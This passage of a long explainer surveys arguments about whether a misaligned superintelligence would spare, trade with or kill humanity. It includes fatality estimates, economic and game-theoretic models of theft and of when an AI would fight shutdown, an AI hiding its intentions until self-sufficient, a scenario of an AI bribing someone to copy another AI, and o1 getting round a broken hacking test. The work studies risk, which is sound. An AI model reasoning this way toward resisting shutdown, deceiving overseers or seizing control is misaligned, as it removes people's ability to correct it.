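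But an easily satisfied AI might not be the last one people built. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI made an AI that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as an example of the persistence that companies want. In a hacking test, the computer o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and got the hidden text. Humanity's fate could therefore depend on the most ambitious AI that anyone builds, even if several others have already left.

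The same prospect gives a departing AI a reason to worry about the people it leaves behind. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people could build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than protecting everything the AI owned from whatever they built next. A commenter replied that the AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human being. If so, it could protect itself without killing people, though it still wouldn't be leaving them alone.

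### The price of a little sunlight

Schmidhuber mentions how little sunlight reaches Earth to show how much more there is elsewhere. Yudkowsky uses almost the same figure to argue that an AI would not spare us. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for the light that now reaches us. The size of that gap is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance. If *r* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight the AI would give up is:

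πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

Yudkowsky's narrow point is that whether Arnault makes a particular $77 purchase depends far more on whether he wants to than on his wealth. Even if he spent at random, he would be unlikely to make that purchase, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases of $77 and there are many more things he could buy. Likewise, a superintelligence with no interest in people, and nothing to gain from trading with them, would have no reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

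If a powerful AI wanted to keep people alive, the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply enough energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. Growing their food on farms would take much more, but still only part of it.

The argument refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because space is big. It doesn't show how likely an AI is to care about people, which Yudkowsky addresses separately. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar view among supporters of the extinction doctrine, who expect that most goals would eventually lead an uncontrolled superintelligence to divert resources from human use.

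### Whether a slight concern would be enough

Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's essay that it does matter how little an AI would give up by sparing people, because even a very weak wish to keep them alive could then be enough. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The damage would come mostly from rapid industrial growth, which could wreck Earth's climate long before the AI had enclosed the Sun. Keeping the planet livable might delay that growth by about a month.

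The longer an AI waits to leave Earth, the fewer resources it can reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies permanently out of range. If, for illustration, it lost access to these resources at a steady rate until none were left after ten billion years, a one-month delay would lose it one part in 120 billion of them.

People spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things they care about only slightly. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of that is $100, and humanity spends much more than that each year on protecting the environment. In an exchange reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, Christiano estimated that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. An AI might acquire some of the same kindness, because developers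 train it to imitate people and reward it for seeming kind.

Christiano found one counterargument convincing. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not very clever, whereas companies keep training AI as it becomes smarter. If kindness often reduced an AI's reward, training might eventually remove it.

Soares agrees that people could have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in exactly the right way, but he thinks its concern would probably take some other form. He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it about friendship rather than just grant its wishes. An AI with a slight interest in humanity might similarly want to improve it, and end up with something that people today would not recognise as human.

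Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples of how an AI's slight concern for humans could go wrong in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* An AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. These examples don't show that slight concern would usually go wrong, and Soares was unsure whether his confidence should be above 90%.

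### How many people might die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over. He describes the notes as "pretty low-effort". He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth. Even so, he expects about 50% of people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at 25%.

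The 50% is an average over many possible outcomes, including some in which everybody dies and others in which almost nobody does. It doesn't mean that Greenblatt expects half of humanity to die.

His calculation considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, which could boil the oceans or destroy the living world for materials. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, for example, or it might be racing against other AIs. The chance that it has a slight reason and that this is enough is therefore:

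85% × 80% = 68%

He rounds this up to 70%. The odds improve a little more because the AI might care about people a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

People could also die in the takeover itself, if killing them helped the AI win or if earlier attempts failed violently. Finally, the AI might want to kill people, or to change them so much that they would consider it as bad as death. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

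| Cause of death | Greenblatt's guess about deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Adding the chances of extinction gives 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects the three causes together to kill about 35% of people on average. The expected share of people who die is then:

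25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

All of these figures are conditional on a takeover. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, they would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by this route.

Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35%. He also gave only a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on them. He placed more hope in the possibility that other powerful beings, such as aliens, would reward the AI for keeping people alive.

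### Where critics differ

One commenter objected that an AI that cared slightly about people would not necessarily give them even a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could slightly prefer a world with people in it but prefer an extra galaxy more. Even a billionth of what it could reach might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

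Greenblatt answered that he meant the kind of concern that makes someone willing to give up a small share of what they have, however rich they are. Most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, even if they usually tried to do as much good as possible. The commenter thought this was natural for humans but a poor description of AI trained by reward. They disagree about how a superintelligence's preferences would work, and studying today's models can't settle the question.

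Levin argued in a 2026 post on LessWrong that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If people saw the oceans heating up, they would fight back, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everybody on board. Levin expects about 89% of people to die if a takeover happens.

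Levin also doubts that an AI would weigh tradeoffs as calmly as Greenblatt assumes, because current models that defy people often seem confused or take on a malicious persona. This worry is reasonable for an AI that resembles today's systems. The argument about resistance is a less convincing criticism of Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion, because in his scenario the AI already has nearly all the power by then. It applies better to the takeover itself, when people might still be able to do some damage.

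Several commenters expected more deaths at that stage. They argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus could deal with all of them. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill surprisingly few people. Another commenter answered that coup leaders want somebody left to rule, while an AI might have no use for subjects. Greenblatt thought that an AI gaining power gradually would still have good reason to avoid killing people, since the deaths could provoke a stronger response.

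Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between AIs. If two AIs double their factories every ten days and one pauses for 30 days to protect people, it will end up with an eighth as many factories as its rival. That delay would barely matter to a single dominant AI, but it could make a competing AI lose the war. So the argument that an AI could spare people with little sacrifice is strongest if one AI is in control or several can cooperate.

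Greenblatt, Christiano and Levin agree that their differences should have little effect on what people do now. A takeover would be worth preventing whether it killed a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths.

### Aliens and simulations

An AI might also spare people because of how other powerful minds could react, since it could not be sure it was alone in the universe. In Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, fast-expanding civilisations may exist but be too distant and too young for their light to have reached us yet. An AI that expected to meet one would have a reason to seem trustworthy, and having treated its makers well might help. Killing people would also be irreversible, so the AI could keep them alive until it knew more.

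An AI might suspect that it was living in a computer simulation run by someone testing how it treated weaker beings. It would then have a reason to behave well, even if its suspicion was wrong.

Sparing people would use so little of an AI's resources that even an unlikely threat could be reason enough to do it. Suppose sparing them would take a billionth of its resources, while aliens angered by their deaths would later take a tenth of everything it had. The AI should spare people if killing them has more than a one in 100 million chance of leading to that loss.

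But some aliens might prefer to deal with a ruthless AI, and whoever ran a simulation might be looking for one. If these possibilities were as likely as the opposite ones and mattered as much, they would cancel out. The AI would have to judge which reaction was more likely, with almost no evidence about either. Aliens who were only curious about humans might be satisfied with frozen specimens.

How an AI makes decisions would matter too. If it considered only the effects of its actions, it would spare people only as long as it expected some benefit. An AI that chose as if it were deciding for every AI that reasons the same way might spare its makers because it wanted similar AIs elsewhere to be cooperative. Philosophers use the term "acausal trade" for deals like this, in which the parties can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. Soares wrote that a closely related idea had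 always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him, though he found it plausible that an AI would sell copies of human minds to aliens.

Sparing people would be weak evidence of an AI's character if it took very few of the AI's resources, just as a $77 donation is weak evidence of a billionaire's. An AI could also kill everyone and fake the evidence that they were doing well. Aliens with advanced AI of their own might not need to judge another AI by how it treated people if they could inspect its code directly. The arguments for sparing people still give an AI some reason to hesitate, but people can do very little now to make them more persuasive.

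### An intact Earth, living people and human control

An AI could keep people alive without preserving the world they live in. It could destroy the environment while people sheltered inside sealed buildings, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers. Greenblatt's rough guesses show how the cost might differ:

| What the AI preserves | Likely delay | Share of its eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
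| Earth's environment | Under a year | Under a billionth |
| People, in shelters if necessary | Under a month | Less than preserving Earth |
| Digital copies of people | Small | Perhaps a trillionth |

Greenblatt doesn't count a digital copy as a death if the person consented to it or would accept it after thinking about it. Many people would disagree. One commenter suspected that a lot of religious people would rather die than have an AI copy their minds and trade them to aliens. An AI could also store the copies and never run them, which Greenblatt does count as death.

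An AI would give up the most by sparing people at the beginning, while it still depends on Earth for its growth. A few decades later, it could give them a whole star, which would be a far smaller share of its resources than it lost through the first month's delay. People would therefore have the best chance of a comfortable future if they survived the early expansion.

Letting people keep control differs from keeping them alive, because people in control could stop the AI from pursuing its goals at all. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive might still refuse to give them an off switch. The argument that keeping people alive would take few resources therefore supports human survival much better than it supports human control.

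Even an AI that left Earth might not give up control of it. It could leave machines behind to watch every laboratory and chip factory so that people couldn't build a rival. People might otherwise live as they liked, but they would depend on the AI's goodwill, as a well-treated pet depends on its owner's. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, someone in that position is unfree even if the master never interferes.

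If the AI left and didn't care what people built next, humanity would still have its governments and could learn from the experience. Some companies would also still want a more useful AI.

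## Whether a powerful AI would trade and cooperate with people

An AI that stays on Earth might find people useful. Ethiopian wolves wander through herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, although they could easily eat them. Zoologists think the wolves spare them because the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are easier prey. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism, and it doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong. People could wipe out honeybees, but they keep hives because bees pollinate their crops.

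Mutualism is less secure once one side can get the same benefit elsewhere. If cheap machines pollinated crops better than bees do, farmers would have less reason to keep hives. What people can offer an AI will probably change too, so its current reasons to cooperate may not last.

### While AI still needs people

AI currently depends on people for almost everything physical. Technicians replace its failed chips, engineers keep the power grid running, and miners and factory workers supply the parts. If an AI killed these people or drove them away, its computers would soon start breaking down. It could do without them only if machines took over all this work.

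The table gives illustrative payoffs to an AI that is deciding whether to attack, before and after it becomes self-sufficient.

| What happens | AI needs people | AI is self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 4 | 4 |
| Only the AI attacks | 2 | 5 |
| Both sides attack | 1 | 1 |
| Only people attack | 0 | 0 |

An AI that needs people does best by keeping the peace, as long as it expects them to do the same. If it expects them to attack, it does better by attacking too, because its payoff is then 1 instead of 0. A self-sufficient AI does better by attacking whether or not people attack. If people's payoffs follow the same pattern as the self-sufficient AI's, both sides attack and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 4 from peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

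An AI that depends on people has a strong reason to cooperate with them, but this protects people less than it seems to. The AI might need only certain workers, such as electricians and chip engineers, and it could pay, deceive or threaten them. Its good behaviour would also be weak evidence of its intentions, because an AI that was only waiting until it had enough robots to replace them would behave well too.

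Companies have a commercial reason to end AI's dependence on people, because robots that could mine metals, make chips and repair power stations would be extremely profitable. An AI preparing to do without people could ask for backup generators and spare computers in other countries, and its owners might see these requests only as sensible precautions.

### Trade, theft and punishment

In Thompson's economic model, an AI has the goal of making paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity, or cutting off its internet access.

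Thompson uses symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative. The AI gains 4 by buying the zinc. If it steals the zinc instead, it gains 10 if people don't punish the theft and loses 5 if they do. People lose 6 if they don't punish the theft.

If people would lose 2 by punishing the AI, they will do it, because losing 2 is better than losing 6. The AI can predict this, so it buys the zinc and gets 4 rather than stealing it and getting −5. Now suppose people would lose 8 by punishing the AI, perhaps because it also runs their hospitals. They would rather lose 6 than 8, so they would let the theft go, and the AI steals the zinc because it can predict this.

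The AI has the same goals in both cases, but it behaves differently because people can withstand the consequences of punishing it in only one of them. A hospital that can run for a week without AI is therefore a small protection against theft, since it makes a threat to cut the AI off more believable.

In practice, people might not notice a theft, or might hesitate to respond. If *q* is the chance that they punish the AI, its average payoff from stealing is:

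10(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 10 − 15*q*

When *q* is above 40%, this is less than the 4 the AI gets from buying. With a harsher penalty, a lower chance of punishment is enough to deter theft. If a punished theft left the AI with −20, stealing and buying would be equally attractive at a 20% chance of punishment. But even a harsh penalty won't deter an AI that is confident nobody will find out, or one so powerful that nobody can punish it.

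### If people cannot punish it

Thompson then considers three situations in which people are too weak to punish the AI.

In the first, several equally strong AIs control different areas, and people can move their business from one to another. An AI that took everything would drive them to a rival, so it has a reason to take less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Suppose it gets 10 this year by taking everything, but only 5 in each later year because people have left. If it takes a smaller share, they stay and it gets 7 every year. Let *δ* be its patience, meaning the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Taking the smaller share is at least as good when:

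7 ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 10 + 5*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

That is true when *δ* is at least 0.6, meaning the AI values next year's gains at least 60% as much as this year's. The AIs could also agree not to compete, which would leave people with no better AI to deal with.

In the second situation, a single AI rules and people cannot leave. It still has a reason to tax them instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose all their zinc will stop mining it. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a settled dictator may treat people better than a roving bandit does. With the same payoffs as before, the AI again taxes if its patience is at least 0.6. Thompson expects it to be patient, since software with backups has no natural lifespan. The AI might also promise a fixed tax rate so that people feel safe enough to produce more.

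The third situation is bleaker, because the AI gets only one chance to take anything and has no reason to protect future production. People can respond by producing only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it must pay in advance to get more. Thompson bases this case on economist Peter Leeson's research into how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. If the delivered zinc is worth 4 to the AI, and it could get 3 right away by doing something else, it will pay in advance as long as its patience over the waiting period is at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people, who go on living at subsistence level.

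Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, all three would occur together 12.5% of the time. But the first two are probably linked, because an AI strong enough to ignore every government might also be strong enough to defeat its rivals, which would leave the AI's patience as people's only protection.

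### When patience makes an AI more dangerous

Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but it can have the opposite effect when people might switch the AI off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a misaligned AI would do better to seize control than to go on cooperating. The answer depends on four quantities:

- *r*, the reward the AI gets in each period while it is running
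- *γ*, its patience, or the value of a reward next period compared with the same reward now
- *p*, the chance in each period that people shut it down for good
- *C*, the one-off cost of fighting people for control

If the AI cooperates, it collects *r* in each period until people shut it down, which is worth *r* ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) on average. If it fights, it pays *C*, gives up its reward for the first period and then runs forever. That is worth *γr* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*. Setting *r* to 1, it prefers to fight when:

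*C* < *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

In one of Saklakov's examples, the AI's patience is 0.99 and it faces a 1% chance of shutdown in each period. Cooperation is worth about 50.25 periods of reward and permanent control is worth 99, so the AI will fight if it would lose less than about 48.75 periods of reward by fighting. An AI with a patience of 0.9 and a 10% risk would fight only if it would lose less than about 3.7. With a patience of 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not fight even if it would lose nothing by fighting.

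The two models are compatible. A very patient AI might first take away people's ability to shut it down, as Saklakov's model predicts, and then tax them lightly for centuries, as Thompson's predicts.

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, which makes fighting look much better than it would be in practice. If an attempt succeeded only half the time and failure left the AI with nothing, fighting in the first example would be worth 49.5 before costs, slightly less than cooperating. Doubt about who would win could therefore prevent conflict even with a very patient AI.

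People could also make cooperation more valuable to the AI. If they cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, the most reward the patient AI would give up to seize control would fall from 48.75 to about 8. Trade could have a larger effect. If working with people doubled the AI's reward and fighting them ended that benefit, cooperation would be worth 100.5 and control 99, so the AI would have no reason to fight even if seizing control required no other sacrifice.

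The chance of shutdown in this model doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, whereas an AI can avoid Thompson's punishments by not stealing. Switching off only the AIs that break the rules gives AIs a reason to obey. But companies routinely replace their AI models when better ones are ready, which gives even a well-behaved AI a reason to resist.

Saklakov argues that if people know an AI would lose nothing by fighting, they will try to shut it down first. Peace is therefore stable only if the AI would be worse off after a fight and people know this.

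### Comparative advantage and the horses

Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence might want things that people make. This is the economic rule that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc but have even better uses for its time, such as designing spacecraft.

For example, suppose that in one hour an AI can produce 100 drug designs or repair 20 machines, while a person can produce one design or repair two machines. For each repair, the AI gives up five designs, but the person gives up only half a design. If the AI gives the person two designs per repair, the person can spend an hour doing two repairs and receive four designs instead of making one. The AI gives up four designs for the two repairs instead of the ten it would lose by doing them itself, so both gain even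 though the AI is better at both jobs.

Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic and gives a similar example of two countries that trade hot dogs for buns. But he points out that it depends on both parties' labour continuing to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, yet many were sent to glue factories because their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people living there, but they often took the land instead because it could be worth more to them than anything its owners had to sell.

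The same could happen to people. Suppose a plot of land grows enough food for one worker, whose repairs are worth $30 a day to an AI. Solar panels on the same plot could power machines that earn the AI $300 a day. The AI gains more by trading with the worker than by ignoring the worker, as the rule predicts, but it gains even more by taking the land. The argument about sunlight in the previous section applies the same logic to the solar system.

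This objection most weakens Thompson's case of the patient ruler, in which taking everything lowers the AI's later income, from 7 a year to 5 in the example. If the AI could fill the land with machines that earned it 12 a year, taking everything would be the better choice however patient it was, and more patience would make that choice more attractive.

Thompson's other two cases without punishment also depend on AIs valuing human labour. Rival AIs will compete for people only if their labour is useful, and people can't deter an AI from taking a zinc mine by refusing to work there if it doesn't need them. Only the case in which people can punish theft avoids this weakness, because a fine or a power cut hurts the AI whatever human labour is worth.

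Unlike horses, people own land. If an AI respected property, people could rent their land to it for up to $300 a day and live well without working. If it didn't, the land's value would be its motive for driving them out. Trade can therefore make people better off under a system of property rights, but something other than trade has to make the AI respect those rights.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human work to keep its value for longer than many people think, because people may remain better than AI at some tasks and AI may be too busy with more valuable work to do the others. This is plausible while chips are scarce. But unlike a human expert, an AI that runs short of time can copy itself. Once another copy and a robot can repair a machine for $1, nobody will pay a person more than $1 to do it, which may be too little to live on.

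Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own. It would have little reason to steal, but its factories might poison the air. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were greater. However, trying harder wouldn't help if they had nothing to offer that the AI wanted, and they would be least likely to have something when the harm was greatest.

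### Contracts and property for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give AI systems a legal reason to stay peaceful. They consider AI that is roughly as capable as people and at least somewhat misaligned. Under current law, such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to replace it with a better-aligned one, because an AI that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. The AI would expect this and try to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each tries to disable the other first.

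They reject two simpler legal solutions. The first is to impose duties on AI and punish it for breaking them, but an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to fear from a court. The second is to give AI a right not to be shut down without good reason. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable, and even a credible promise might not make peace the better choice for both sides. The right also creates no new benefits to share, because the AI gains security only by people losing control.

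A treaty in which both sides promised never to attack would also fail, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might, for example, trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use on its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides a little better off. After billions of deals, both would have a lot to lose from a war. The proposal doesn't require AI to be conscious, since companies already have these rights and aren't thought to be conscious.

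In the earlier table, a self-sufficient AI gained 1 more by attacking than by keeping the peace. If trade were worth an extra 0.1 a year to it, ten years of trade would make up the difference. But the AI could trade for ten years and then attack. For it to keep the peace, future trade must always be worth more to it than victory. This is most likely while the AI needs people, and least likely once it can replace everything they sell.

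Property might do more for safety by giving AI something to lose. A court can fine an AI that has money in a bank, or require a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. In Thompson's terms, people lose little by punishing the AI this way, so the threat is believable. Salib and Goldstein also see these basic rights as a necessary first step towards enforceable duties for AI.

AI companies would probably object to giving AIs property rights. They spend billions of dollars on AI because they expect to keep what it earns, and an AI with property rights would keep some of that money. A company might also reasonably worry that its AI would use the money to buy computers the company couldn't control, because an AI that saved and invested would gain power along with its wealth.

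### Why a settlement might fail

A broader settlement might divide resources or territory between people and AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard theory of why countries fight to examine whether such bargains would hold. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some deal to fighting. If people and AI each have a 50% chance of winning a war over 100 units of resources, and the war would destroy 20 of those units, each side can expect 40 units from fighting. A peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both.

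The deal becomes impossible if both sides are too confident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 units from war, and no division of 100 units can give both 56. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Test scores don't show how an AI would perform in a war, there would be no earlier wars to learn from, and many people might refuse to believe that software could beat them. Each side would also have a reason to bluff.

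Even if people and an AI agree on the odds of winning a war today, those odds may change. If the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90%, it will later expect 72 units from war and demand at least that much, leaving people no more than 28. People who foresee this might prefer to fight now for an expected 40. The AI could promise never to renegotiate, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Similarly, the ancient Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

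Some of the things people most want from a settlement would change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and it has no guarantee that people won't use the switch to impose a worse deal. An AI that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger, and people have no guarantee that it won't do the same to them. Compromise doesn't help much, because even a limited right to self-improvement gives the AI a limited advantage in the next negotiation.

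A war that did start might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes agree, without saying so, to stop at a coastline or to spare each other's cities. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare in return.

Goldstein's proposals respond to these problems. Better measurement of what AI can do would help both sides agree on who would win a conflict. A cap on improvements in AI would slow the shift in power. Giving AI some territory would create borders that both sides could recognise, and AI systems could take part in politics as citizens of existing countries or of their own democratic state. The cap seems the most useful of these, because a stable balance of power would make every other promise easier to believe. But it would require competing companies and countries to hold back, which they have found difficult so far.

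All of this assumes that AI and people are fairly evenly matched. Goldstein says that bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the ants can't do them any real harm in return. Between those extremes, a settlement could still be bad for people. An AI that expected to lose 2% of its resources in a war would have no selfish reason to offer people more than 2% to avoid it. Housing eight billion people at Bangladesh's density, about 1,300 per square kilometre, would take about 4% of the world's land, not counting most of the farms that feed them.

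People could bargain for more if they could make a war more damaging to the AI, for instance by threatening to destroy chip factories. The threat would be credible only if they could still carry it out after losing and were willing to destroy things they also needed.

### Who answers for the harm

Other critics object to AI rights in principle. Leo XIV (2026) told AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that machines are tools and not persons, because they have no body and feel neither joy nor pain (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* quotes his warning that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility". He said that people who suffered harm could find themselves facing "a faceless entity".

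The Pope's point about experience doesn't count against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because they would use legal rights to influence AI's behaviour and make no claim about what it feels. His point about responsibility is more serious. Suppose an AI with $10,000 causes $10 million of damage. If the law holds only the AI responsible, its victims will recover almost nothing, and the company that built it won't have to pay. Companies could even set up AIs with little money to take risks for them.

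Lawmakers could reduce this danger by keeping an AI's makers liable or by requiring every AI that owns property to carry insurance. But a company that has to pay for whatever its AI does will want the power to stop it, including by switching it off. Protecting victims this way would bring back some of the conflict that giving AIs rights was supposed to end.

Leo XIV also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control. Giving AIs a right to buy and sell doesn't necessarily conflict with that. An AI could have a bank account without having any say over a prison or an army, just as a company can. A separate AI state with its own police would be much harder to reconcile with his view.

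### Peace without control

An AI could keep every bargain it made with people and still leave them powerless. Thompson treats the possibility that an AI would enslave humanity as a version of the patient ruler. He expects the AI's self-interest to prevent pointless cruelty, because a sensible slave-owner would provide food, education and healthcare if these made people more productive. Permanent slavery is better than extinction, but it is still an existential catastrophe by any reasonable definition. Thompson says humanity would avoid catastrophe under such a ruler, but he means only that the AI would not take everything.

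People who traded with a superintelligence could be comfortable but powerless, like bees kept by a beekeeper. The beekeeper protects the bees from disease and gives them somewhere to live, but also decides where they live and how much honey they keep.

Fair trade between free parties could still lead to gradual disempowerment if AI systems saved more than people did and came to own most of the economy. Granting AI systems citizenship could speed this up, because software is easy to copy. In a country with 40 million voters, an AI that could run 50 million copies of itself would win every election if each copy had a vote.

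Governments could guard against this by limiting how much computing power an AI may own, letting it own property but not vote, or granting its rights for ten years at a time. Each of these would help people keep control. But an AI that knew people could take its rights away in ten years would have less reason to rely on those rights, and more reason to use the time to make itself independent.

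## How the paths compare and how experts rank them

The seven cases overlap, but they differ in how fast they unfold, what they require and whether people could recover. The table compares the versions that end in catastrophe, using rough judgements.

| Case | Speed | Must the AI be misaligned? | Must people intend harm? | Warning | Chance of recovery | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
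| Terminator scenario | Minutes to start the war, years to fight it | Yes | No | Almost none | Fair, if the AI attacks too early | Films, tests of shutdown resistance |
| Sudden takeover | Days to months | Yes | No | Some, but easy to misread | Very low | Real incidents, laboratory tests, reasoning |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | No | No | Years, but no clear alarm | Good early, low later | History, economic models |
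| AI-enabled human takeover | Days for a coup, years from inside a government | No | Yes | Little if the AI's loyalty is hidden | Low if the regime dominates the world | History of coups, scenarios |
| War and deliberate mass harm | Minutes to months | No | Only for a deliberate attack | Minutes to weeks | Fairly good if enough people survive | History, war games with AI |
| AI that leaves or ignores people | Unknown | Usually | No | Little | Good if Earth stays habitable | Analogies, rough estimates |
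| AI that trades | Years to decades | No | No | Years | Depends on what people still own | Economic models |

Because the Terminator scenario is one kind of sudden takeover, it can't be more likely than sudden takeover as a whole.

War is the path with the best historical evidence, and humanity would have a fairly good chance of recovering from it. The evidence is weaker for the paths that would be hardest to reverse, partly because a permanent loss of control can happen only once. This makes the likelihood of those paths less certain, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely.

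A slow path can also end quickly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading had spread through American stock markets over several years. Then one large sell order set off a chain of reactions among trading programs, and in less than half an hour shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded. A society that had handed its essential services to AI might not recover as easily.

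### Sorting catastrophes by who means to kill

Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone by who, if anyone, intended the killing. Their categories, in order, are unintentional killing and killing intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one that fits. If an army's drones killed most of humanity and a misaligned AI then killed the survivors, the whole catastrophe would count as intended by a state.

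One unintentional scenario is a version of gradual disempowerment in which robots gain legal rights, earn their own money and outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve.

In one scenario of intentional killing by AI, a social media system tries to avoid being switched off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more capable AI, and the two systems take over the internet. Some people accept them as a government, others fight, and a world war follows. The survivors live pleasantly until the machines' economy no longer needs them, and then the AI harvests them for materials. The scenario combines a sudden takeover, a war, a comfortable life without power, and an AI that spares people only while they are useful.

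The taxonomy is helpful for assigning blame but less helpful for choosing a remedy. If a superintelligence boiled the oceans while building factories, without wanting anyone dead, the taxonomy would class the deaths as unintentional, along with starvation in an economy run by obedient machines. Better alignment might prevent the first disaster but not the second. The taxonomy also covers only killing, so it leaves out a permanent dictatorship whose subjects survive.

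### How one path leads to another

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a path much like Kasirzadeh's accumulative one, in which some harms from AI could leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated cyberattacks could exhaust governments, much as Covid left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in stopping it, while disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what was wrong.

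A society in this condition would be easier for a misaligned AI to take over, as in Christiano's story of slow failure. Bales adds that an attempt would be less risky for the AI, so even one with only a moderate desire for power might try.

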